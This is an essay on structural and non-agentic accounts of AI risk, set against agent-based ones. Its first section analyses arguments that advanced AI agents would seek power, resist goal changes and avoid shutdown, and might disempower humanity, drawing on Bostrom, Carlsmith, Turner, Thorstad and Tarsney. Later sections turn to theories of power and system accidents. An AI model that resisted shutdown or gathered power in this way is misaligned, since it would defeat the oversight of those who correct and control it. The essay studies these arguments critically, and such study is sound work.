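# Structural and non-agentic accounts of how advanced AI could cause harm

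## Agents, goals and structure: what the two kinds of account claim

Structural and non-agentic accounts of AI risk explain how advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm without any one party, human or machine, aiming at it. In the better-known accounts, the harm comes from an agent's goals. Either an AI system pursues the wrong goal and gathers the power to achieve it, or a person uses a powerful system against others.

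An agent-based account (unrelated to agent-based modelling, the simulation technique) explains harm through the goals and choices of one or more identifiable agents. A structural account explains harm through the arrangement of actors, incentives and dependencies, so it would still hold if different actors were in the same positions. Suppose a driver who is reading a message hits a pedestrian at a crossing hidden by a bend, where careful drivers have repeatedly had the same accident. An agent-based account would explain the collision by the driver's choice to read the message, and a structural account would explain it by the hidden crossing. Both may be true of the same collision, but punishing the driver would not make the crossing easier to see.

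### Agents and what they want

An agent is a system that represents goals, predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them accordingly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a similar definition of what it calls agentic planning. Its main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also qualifies as an agent because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. Thermostats and forest fires do not qualify. Each brings about the same kind of result fairly reliably, but neither uses a model of the world to decide what to do. A program that merely writes a business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it produces the plan to further a goal of its own.

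Agents value some things for their own sake (final goals) and others as means (instrumental goals). Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action because they help with other goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's current final goals, reasoning better, having better technology and having more resources.

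The standard illustration comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which imagines a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal, although it has no ill will toward people.

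Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone would not keep a machine from pursuing a harmful one. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve making paperclips as well as human welfare. He also qualifies his convergence thesis, though later summaries often leave this out. His most dramatic cases involve a superintelligence without serious rivals. An agent among others of similar strength may not benefit from grabbing resources, and he says that such strategic considerations are poorly understood and may qualify his examples considerably.

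### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith turned this picture into an argument with separate premises, so that readers could identify which ones they disagreed with. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* is the kind of thinking in the example of the trip to San Francisco. *Strategic awareness* means having a model of the world that represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or holding power over people. A system with this property could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

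The argument runs as follows, with each premise conditional on the ones before it and 2070 as the deadline.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. Carlsmith put this at roughly 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. He uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, though nobody values the flammability.
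3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, on a scale of, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

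His overall estimate in April 2021 was about 5%, which he called highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Premises 3 to 5 rely on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives power-seeking so much weight because a capable agent that needed power for its goals would work against people trying to fix the harm it caused. He contrasts this with an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but engineers can repair the system because it is not trying to gain more control or keep them out. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it.

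### How much the convergence arguments show

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that this reasoning needs a stronger form of instrumental convergence than anyone has established. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would do so to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Carlsmith's conclusion needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is much stronger than either of the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even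 if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

One way to close the gap is to argue that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intended. Thorstad accepts that they will often fail to some degree, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned and threaten nobody. The documented failures he reviews are mostly modest and often involve very simple systems. For example, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to hoard keys and ignore the chests. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give every living human a tumour to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sound moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system with quite different aims could state the same reasons equally well. Thorstad himself notes that a system bent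 on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it.

The other way is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward. Suppose one state's possible futures include a copy, under relabelling, of all of another's. They proved that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the first state gives the agent at least as much power as the second, and that moving towards such states tends to be the best policy. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

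Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes what people conclude from it. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and only a conjecture connects it with taking resources from everyone else. The result also depends on modelling shutdown as a single state the agent can't leave. If we replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that the number of states in Dreamland is no reason to go there, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

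Thorstad's deepest objection is to permuting an agent's values across outcomes. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut itself down. Most permutations would assign the 3 to a different outcome, but the agent acts on the values it has, and its training did not assign them at random. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he was never close to having the reverse preference, even though it is a possible permutation of his values.

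*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique, describes what it calls the wise fool problem. The models treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. A defender can appeal to orthogonality, since an agent can understand a reason without caring about it. Thorstad replies that defenders must argue for this indifference instead of assuming it. That seems right, and it moves the dispute from geometry to what training does to particular systems.

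In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) rebuilds the thesis that they would on more general foundations, and finds some truth in it. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and excludes no pattern of preferences. One position confers more power than another if it makes a larger set of lotteries available. If the smaller set lies wholly in the interior of the larger one, an agent with random utilities is certain to choose the position with the larger set. If only a relabelled copy of the smaller set lies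 there, the agent is still more likely than not to choose that position.

But many positions cannot be ranked. A small instance of Tarsney's proof has four outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster (utility 0 for that outcome, 1 for the rest) does better with the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome (utility 1 for that outcome, 0 for the rest) does better with the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which option a random agent will probably take therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we don't know that if we don't know what goals agents have.

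But nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would be tempted by near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The exceptions are agents whose prospects are already very good without that power, or who would have to give up a lot to seek it. He concludes that convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many strong actors, where nobody can hope for such power and trying to get it is very risky.

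Carlsmith has reached a similar view. In his 2021 report, he observed that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In a later essay, he concedes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, since an agent with some incentive to seek power may have better reasons not to. He considers an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She would have a 50% chance of success and would live on the run afterwards. Whether she tries depends on how content she is in her job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Scruples and fear of failure would hardly matter to an AI system that could take over the world easily and by many routes, because it would be unlikely to fail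 and could probably find a route it didn't object to. Even a weak form of instrumental convergence would then be enough to lead it to seek power.

Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest in a world where many agents have comparable power, and weakest in one where a single system could easily get nearly everything. A defender can add, as Tarsney does, that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Neither side has shown which of these two worlds to expect.

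### What survives if the objection succeeds

A structural account of AI risk could hold even if Thorstad is right and AI systems turn out to have the scruples of ordinary people. Fishing crews with ordinary scruples have emptied fishing grounds. No skipper needed to want this, because each knew that others would catch any fish he left, and different skippers under the same rules would have done the same. Neither this explanation nor a structural account of AI risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so refuting that claim would not undermine either. Structural accounts apply most naturally to a world with many actors, where the argument from power-seeking is weakest.

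A structural account, however, has to explain why people would not fix the problem. Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct a harm when no AI is resisting them. A structural account must therefore show that people cannot see the damage, cannot agree on its source, or would each lose too much by stopping alone.

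Some arguments combine the two kinds of account. Carlsmith describes his argument as one version of the worry among others, and his second premise is about incentives that would affect any developer. The argument becomes agent-based at the third premise, which is about the objectives of the AI systems themselves.

### Three meanings of "non-agentic"

The word "non-agentic" often travels with "structural", and it can cover three claims that need different evidence.

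Calling an account non-agentic can mean that the AI involved is not an agent. Suppose a spam filter puts a hospital's letter in the junk folder, and the patient misses her appointment. The filter sorted the letter by its resemblance to other text and had no plan for the patient. Whether this claim holds depends on what engineers build. In 2021 Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. In his later essay he holds that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for dangerous agency, and that companies are deliberately building towards the rest. As that work proceeds, an account limited to AI that is not an agent will apply to a smaller share of systems.

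It can mean that agents take part but none of them intends or controls the outcome. At a concert, the front row stands up for a better view, the row behind stands to see over it, and soon everyone is standing and nobody sees any better than before. Everyone in the hall is an agent who chose sensibly. Replacing them with cleverer people would not help, and might lead everyone to stand sooner. Proving that AI systems plan, or even that they faithfully do what their users want, would not refute this claim.

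Or it can mean that the process also produces the agents and their interests. Suppose a girl grows up in a town that is being rebuilt around the car. The shops move out to the ring road and the bus stops running. By thirty she wants a car, thinks of herself as a driver and votes for wider roads, though nobody tricked or forced her. An explanation that starts with her preference for driving leaves out how the town helped form it. Social theorists call this constitutive power, which works by forming people's identities, interests and options. Harm of this kind is harder to establish than the harm in the concert hall, where the audience could agree that they would all rather sit down. Judged by the wishes she now has, the town suits her, so anyone who thinks she has lost something must appeal to a different standard.

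## Power in social theory before the AI debate, 1957 to 2016

The idea that power can form people's wants, as the town formed the girl's wish for a car, grew out of dissatisfaction with Max Weber's simpler account. Early in the twentieth century Weber, a founder of sociology, defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. On this definition power belongs to somebody, and it shows when two people want different things and one of them gets his way. From the 1960s, theorists argued first that power can work without an open dispute, then without anyone feeling aggrieved, and finally without anyone wielding it.

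### One actor's power over another

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined the older idea of power in a way that researchers could measure. He proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight has power over them.

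Dahl measured the amount of power, M, as the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a student will read a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request that his son mow the lawn reliably makes the son go swimming instead. Dahl added that A must act before B responds, and that the two must be connected in some way. He doubted that anyone could add up an actor's power into one total. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit, but he saw no way to say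 whether he or the police had more power.

Dahl wrote that his measure does not depend on what A intends, and the example of the father with the unmown lawn shows why. Later writers still often describe his account as a theory of deliberate control. Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, list intention among its defining features. The more serious limit is that the measure starts with two actors who already have their own aims, and records only whether one changes what the other does.

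Lukes (2005), in *Power*, first published in 1974, describes how Dahl then studied New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and recorded whose proposals passed and who vetoed others' proposals. Different people prevailed on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued that an elite at the top of business, government and the military dominated the United States, and Dahl complained that Mills had never tested this claim against particular decisions.

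### Grievances that never reach a vote

In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that counting who wins decisions leaves out the disputes that never come to a decision. They argued that people also have power to the extent that they put up barriers to the public airing of conflicts, consciously or not. For example, different factions might win on a city council each week while its procedures keep one subject off the agenda for decades. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making. They took the idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias", meaning that any way of organising politics makes some conflicts easy to raise and others hard.

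Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, replied that infinitely many things fail to happen in any city. He argued that an outsider who decides which of them matter, without considering what residents want or do, is likely to find what he expected.

The best answer to Polsby is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes recounts at length. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, acted against pollution in 1949. Gary, which had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, did not act until 1962. US Steel hardly intervened. One campaigner remembered executives who would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. According to Crenson, the company's reputation for power was enough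 to delay action, because people anticipated how it would react. He also examined interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had such a reputation.

East Chicago gives us a reason to think that Gary would have acted sooner under different conditions, which is what Polsby said the critics could not provide. The comparison is imperfect, since the two cities also differed in their party organisations. Lukes also assumes that cleaning the air would not have put people out of work. If residents thought it would, some may have kept quiet because they preferred their wages to clean air. A company on which a whole city's wages depend would still have power over the city, but it would be the ordinary kind that Dahl described.

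Bachrach and Baratz also left it unclear what a nondecision is. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique in the *American Political Science Review*, objects that they fail to separate covert control from a more general bias in the political system. The two call for different remedies. Voters can remove councillors who meet in private to suppress a complaint, but if the rules allow only property owners to complain, replacing the councillors does not by itself give tenants a way to do so.

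### Wants that power has shaped

Bachrach and Baratz still looked for a grievance. They thought an observer who found none, open or hidden, had to presume that people agreed with the existing order. Lukes thinks this presumption rules out by definition the most effective use of power, which is to shape what people want so that no conflict arises. He calls shaping people's wants the third dimension of power. The first is winning open disputes, and the second is keeping disputes off the agenda.

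The third dimension of power requires distinguishing what people want from what is in their interests. Lukes holds that B's real interests are whatever B would choose independently of A's power, for instance through democratic participation. Anyone who claims that A has shaped B's wants must therefore show that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and identify the mechanism by which A prevented this.

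He suggests that researchers look at moments when power relaxes, such as the months of reform in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and at what people do when they see a way out. At various times Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the Indian caste system, converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality and offered an escape from caste. These conversions count against the view, held by many outsiders, that people within the caste system really agreed on its hierarchy.

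These conversions are good evidence that the agreement was not genuine, but weaker evidence that power had shaped anyone's wants. People who leave at the first opportunity may have wanted to leave all along and kept quiet because protest was dangerous. The anthropologist James Scott argued similarly that subordinate people are nearly always resisting, often in secret. Lukes replies that this is unlikely ever to be the full explanation, which seems right, but a researcher can't tell from silence alone whether power has shaped people's wants or they are keeping quiet out of prudence.

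### Foucault and the making of subjects

Lukes broadened the account of what power can do, but he still assumed that some person or organisation exercises it and could have acted differently. The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault largely did without that assumption. His central case in *Discipline & Punish* (Foucault, 1995; first published in French in 1975) is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century.

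The Panopticon's cells form a ring around a central tower. Each cell runs the full depth of the building and has two windows, one facing the tower and one facing outwards, so that daylight from behind makes the prisoner visible to a supervisor in the tower. Foucault points out that the Panopticon encloses its prisoners as a dungeon does, but doesn't keep them in the dark or hide them.

The prisoner can't see whether anyone is in the tower, so he has to behave as if someone is always watching, even when the tower is empty. For this reason Foucault treats power as a set of relations and not as a possession. The power comes from how the tower, the windows and the people are arranged, so replacing the supervisor would not change it.

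Power of this kind also produces skills, habits and records. Prison rules forbid certain acts, but drill, timetables and constant observation also train a man to be punctual, skilled and obedient, which makes his body more useful and less able to resist. Officials can use records of what they observe to compare each prisoner with a norm and class him as normal or abnormal, reformed or dangerous. In time he may come to see himself in those terms and supervise his own conduct without being forced to.

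Foucault saw the same technique in factories, schools, barracks and hospitals, and other scholars have found it well outside institutions. Lukes quotes the philosopher Sandra Bartky on the woman who checks her make-up half a dozen times a day and monitors everything she eats. Nobody orders her to do this, but she holds herself to a standard she did not set, and she may feel in control while she does it.

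In *The Subject and Power* (1982), Foucault wrote that his aim over the previous twenty years had been to write a history of the ways our culture turns human beings into subjects. He used "subject" to mean both someone under another's rule and someone with an identity and a point of view. By then he was giving people more room to act. He wrote that no relationship of power exists without a possible means of escape. In this sense, guards exercise power over a prisoner only if he walks to his cell himself when he could have done something else, not if they carry him there by force.

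Foucault's account provides little evidence about real prisons. Lukes observes that Foucault was describing designs, not practices, and Foucault called the Panopticon the diagram of a mechanism in its ideal form, without obstacles, resistance or friction. He shows how reformers hoped to form people, but says little about how often the discipline worked or how actual prisoners and schoolchildren evaded it.

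### Structure as the medium and the result of action

In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens offered an explanation of why a social arrangement can last when no one in particular upholds it. He defined structure as the rules and resources that people draw on when they act, and argued that it is both the medium and the result of their action.

Language is his clearest example. A woman who asks for the salt in English uses a grammar and vocabulary that she did not invent. She also helps to keep English in use, though she doesn't intend to. The rules of English limit what she can say, but they also make it possible for her to say anything. Nobody owns or administers these rules, and they would disappear if everyone stopped following them.

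Car-centred towns grow in the same way. A man buys a car because the shops have moved to the ring road. His purchase takes one more passenger off the bus and gives the planners one more reason to widen the road, so the next family has a stronger reason to buy a car than he had. Everyone in this process still makes choices. Giddens insisted that an agent is someone who could have acted otherwise, and that even people in weak positions keep some influence over those above them. But the ability to act otherwise does not always let one person change much, just as a speaker who can coin a word still can't abolish the past tense.

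### Barnett and Duvall's four types

By the end of the twentieth century, scholars had several ideas of power that seemed to compete. Barnett and Duvall, who study international relations, argued that these ideas describe different forms of power that can all be present at once. They define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape actors' capacity to control their own fate. They classify it by whether it works through what existing actors do to one another (interaction) or makes the actors what they are (constitution), and by whether the connection between the parties is direct or diffuse.

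| | Direct | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Compulsory power: one actor controls another's actions or circumstances | Institutional power: actors affect distant others through rules and procedures |
| Constitution | Structural power: two positions define each other, and with them the capacities and interests of whoever fills them | Productive power: shared categories and bodies of knowledge form people's identities and options |

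For Barnett and Duvall, a state exercises compulsory power when it uses its army to make another state change its policy. It also does so when its bombs kill civilians by accident, because Barnett and Duvall, unlike many theorists, do not require intention. Their example of institutional power is the agenda of the United Nations, from which women's rights were missing for decades after the Second World War. Their standard case of structural power is master and slave. Neither position can exist without the other, and the relation between them determines what each person can do and has reason to want. Their example of productive power is the use of the categories "civilian" and "combatant" in the laws of war. These categories are shaped by ideas about men and women, and they protect some people and put others at risk of death.

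Constitutive power, as the previous section used the term, covers both kinds of power in the lower row of the table, structural and productive. "Structural power" is a narrower term than "structural account". For example, biased voting rules are a case of institutional power, but an explanation that relies on them is a structural account, because the bias would remain if different delegates took the seats.

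Several types of power can work together. The UN's Global Compact, which asks companies to adopt principles on matters such as labour and human rights, has almost no resources. But Barnett and Duvall note that it gives campaigners recognised standing to shame companies (compulsory power) and sets up new rules (institutional power). Its founders also hoped to create a new kind of actor, the socially responsible corporation, which would restrain itself because it saw itself as responsible (productive power).

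### Whether the concept still excludes anything

If power includes armies, agendas, social positions and the meanings of words, it may seem to include every social influence and so explain none of them. The organisation theorist James March called power "a disappointing concept" in 1966. Twenty years later Bruno Latour, known for actor-network theory, argued that scholars should abandon the concept because they need to explain power rather than use it as an explanation. For example, a general who says that his troops advanced because he has power over them is saying only that they obeyed.

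Barnett and Duvall reply that their concept of power excludes some social causation, such as when one person freely persuades another or a group freely agrees to act together. They add that wholly voluntary persuasion and agreement are rare, which weakens the reply. They also reject a tidier proposal by the political scientist Stefano Guzzini to keep the word "power" for effects that an actor intends and call impersonal effects "governance".

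In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss another way of narrowing the concept of power, which counts people who get what they want without trying as lucky, not powerful. For example, a landlord whose flats double in value because the city opens a station nearby has done nothing to his tenants. It seems fair to call him lucky as long as he doesn't use his position to raise their rent.

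Much of this dispute is about words, since what we call the landlord doesn't change the tenants' rent. It matters more whether an explanation based on power could be shown to be false. Lukes makes this possible by asking for a reason to think that people would otherwise have acted differently and a mechanism that prevented them from doing so. Crenson's account of Gary would have failed if East Chicago had been just as slow to act. Foucault's claim that surveillance makes people police themselves can't be tested in a comparable way until someone compares prisons, schools or offices with more and less surveillance. The objection that the concept of power is too broad therefore applies to particular studies, especially those that assume the effect without testing it.

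### Sandy and responsibility without blame

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known example of a structural harm in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death. Sandy, a single mother of two, works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her building to convert it. Flats near her job are too expensive, and the bus journey from the places she can afford is very long, so she spends her savings on a car. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the waiting list is about two years long. She eventually finds a small flat she can afford, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she cannot pay after buying the car. She and her children now face homelessness.

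Nobody in the story has wronged Sandy. The developer followed the law, the officials applied their rules, and the landlord asked all his tenants for the same deposit. Young also denied that Sandy was merely unlucky. The combination of low wages, distant jobs, poor buses and high deposits puts anyone in her position at risk of losing their home, and many people are in it. Young defined structural injustice as existing when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others a wide range of opportunities. It can arise when people pursue their own goals within accepted rules.

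A critic may object that a structural account of harm holds no one responsible. Lukes takes this worry seriously and builds responsibility into his concept of power. In his view, to say that someone has power is to hold him at least partly responsible for the result, so he must have been able to act differently and to find out what would follow. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without checking it exercises power over its customers, but cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Lukes also discusses a housing market in which no one intends the shortage of affordable homes. Politicians who could do something about the shortage and don't are powerful, he argues, and answerable for their failure. He thus traces part of the structural problem to identifiable people, but his account is less helpful where no single politician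 could make much difference.

Young distinguished two kinds of responsibility. Courts usually assign the first by looking back to find who caused a harm and is to blame for it. Under the second, which is forward-looking, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to join with others in changing it, whether or not they have done anything blameworthy. How much a person should do depends on her power over the process, how much she benefits from it, her interest in changing it, and how easily she can act with others. A homeowner who gains from rising prices may therefore owe some effort even if she has never met Sandy. Sandy shares the responsibility too, because she has a strong interest in change and knows what is wrong.

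Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to the book, doubted that Young could leave blame out of her account. She asked why, if a homeowner has a duty to act this year and does nothing, we should not blame her next year. Nussbaum seems right, because a duty that nobody can ever be at fault for neglecting is hardly a duty. Young can accept the point and keep most of her view, since blaming the homeowner for doing nothing is different from blaming her for Sandy's eviction.

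### What makes some power bad

Foucault faces a harder version of the problem because he seems to leave himself no standard by which to condemn anything. He wrote that power reaches everywhere in society, and that each society has its own "regime of truth", its own ways of settling which statements count as true. If so, a critic of the prison is also a product of power, and her standards are only those of another regime. So the philosopher Nancy Fraser asked why, on Foucault's account, anyone ought to resist domination. Foucault's treatment of reform raises the same difficulty. On his account, a prison that replaces flogging with lessons and regular meals controls its inmates more subtly, and he gives no reason to prefer it.

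Late in his life Foucault gave a partial answer by distinguishing influence from domination. People constantly try to influence one another's conduct, he said, and this is not bad in itself. Domination exists where relations have become so fixed that they are permanently unequal and leave very little freedom. A teacher shapes her pupils, but they can argue with her and will leave in a few years, while a prisoner serving a life sentence can neither argue nor leave. Foucault thought the aim should be to keep domination to a minimum.

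Lukes sees this as a retreat, because once Foucault allows that people take up the roles their culture offers them, and sometimes refuse them, he is restating what sociologists have long said about upbringing. The change makes the theory less radical but easier to use. To find out whether power has distorted people's real interests, as Lukes understands them, an observer has to establish what they would have chosen in circumstances that never arose. Foucault's later question only requires looking at what people are still able to do. In the town built around the car, that means asking whether the woman and her neighbours could get the bus back if they came to want it. Foucault assumes without argument that such freedom is worth having, so he leaves Fraser's question unanswered.

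## System accidents and races between competitors, 1984 to 2016

Young's Sandy faced homelessness although everyone she dealt with followed the rules. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had already made a similar point about engineering in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some technologies will eventually fail badly even if nobody who designs or runs them makes a serious mistake. Writers on AI later borrowed his theory, along with an older idea that competing rivals can force one another to give up something they all value.

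### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, he counts four failures.

1. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. This water carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling water.
2. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed, so no water got through.
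3. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, as it should have done, and then stuck open.
4. A recently installed indicator light, meant to warn the operators of this, showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The reactor had shut itself down by then, but its fuel kept giving off heat while the cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started forcing in more water. Pockets of steam pushed up the water level the operators were watching, so the system looked too full, and they cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not realised what was wrong.

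Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of them separately. Perrow also points out that the instruments were correct but misleading, and that the plant's designers had not imagined steam could mislead the operators this way.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow attributed the accident to two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Some chemical plants use waste heat from a later stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can travel backwards through the process. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with another near the end.

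The other property is tight coupling, which means that parts affect one another so quickly and directly that there is little time or slack to intervene. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. When it fails, people can see what is happening but can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take an absent lecturer's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

A system accident requires both complexity and tight coupling. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways the operators don't understand, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they can understand what is happening. Perrow placed technologies on a chart with the two properties as its axes.

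| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

His explanation of system accidents does not require a machine with goals. He later suggested that global financial markets and software failures might belong in the same category as nuclear plants, and writers on AI often cite the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour.

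Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to meet the conflicting demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move quickly and only the people at the top can see the whole plant, but complexity means that operators must be free to act, because only they are close enough to the machinery to make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He concluded that societies should abandon the most dangerous of these technologies, scale them back sharply or redesign them.

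Perrow called system accidents "normal" because he thought they were an inescapable part of the system, however rare. This makes the theory hard to test, because a plant that runs safely for forty years does not refute it. By his own account, the theory explains the near-catastrophe at Three Mile Island and a number of smaller accidents, but not the industrial disasters that killed the most people. He denied that the Challenger, Chernobyl, Bhopal and Exxon Valdez disasters were system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

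Perrow also explained why people leave such dangers in place. Investigators usually blame the operators first, which lets the company train or replace them and leave the plant as it is. Catastrophes are also rare enough that people ignore the danger. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly. None of them was, because the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood without warning, were missing.

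### Organisations that seldom fail

Researchers at Berkeley asked why some hazardous organisations fail much less often than Perrow's theory implies. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied American aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded and moving deck. They found that the crews get around Perrow's dilemma by normally passing orders down through the ranks but letting even the most junior sailor on deck stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior.

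High-reliability theory grew out of this work. Its supporters credit good safety records to leaders who give safety the same priority as performance, a common culture that lets people act on their own judgement, constant learning from near misses, and plenty of backup. They do not assume that people are perfectly rational. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who says they make the more plausible assumption that a well-designed organisation can compensate for human weaknesses.

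Sagan then tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found that Perrow's fit better. Training was often ineffective, and units with their own interests to protect often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. He later argued that backup devices may do more harm than good. In an exchange that Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) summarise, Perrow repeated that system accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

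The evidence from the carriers has a more basic weakness. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), three safety engineers at MIT, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the systems in the Berkeley studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. Its crew knows almost everything technical about the work, whereas the space shuttle, which had a little over 4,000 critical components, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same line of research as the Berkeley studies, concedes that the units originally studied did not necessarily represent their whole organisations. A carrier's good safety record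 therefore does not show that good habits could keep a nuclear plant safe.

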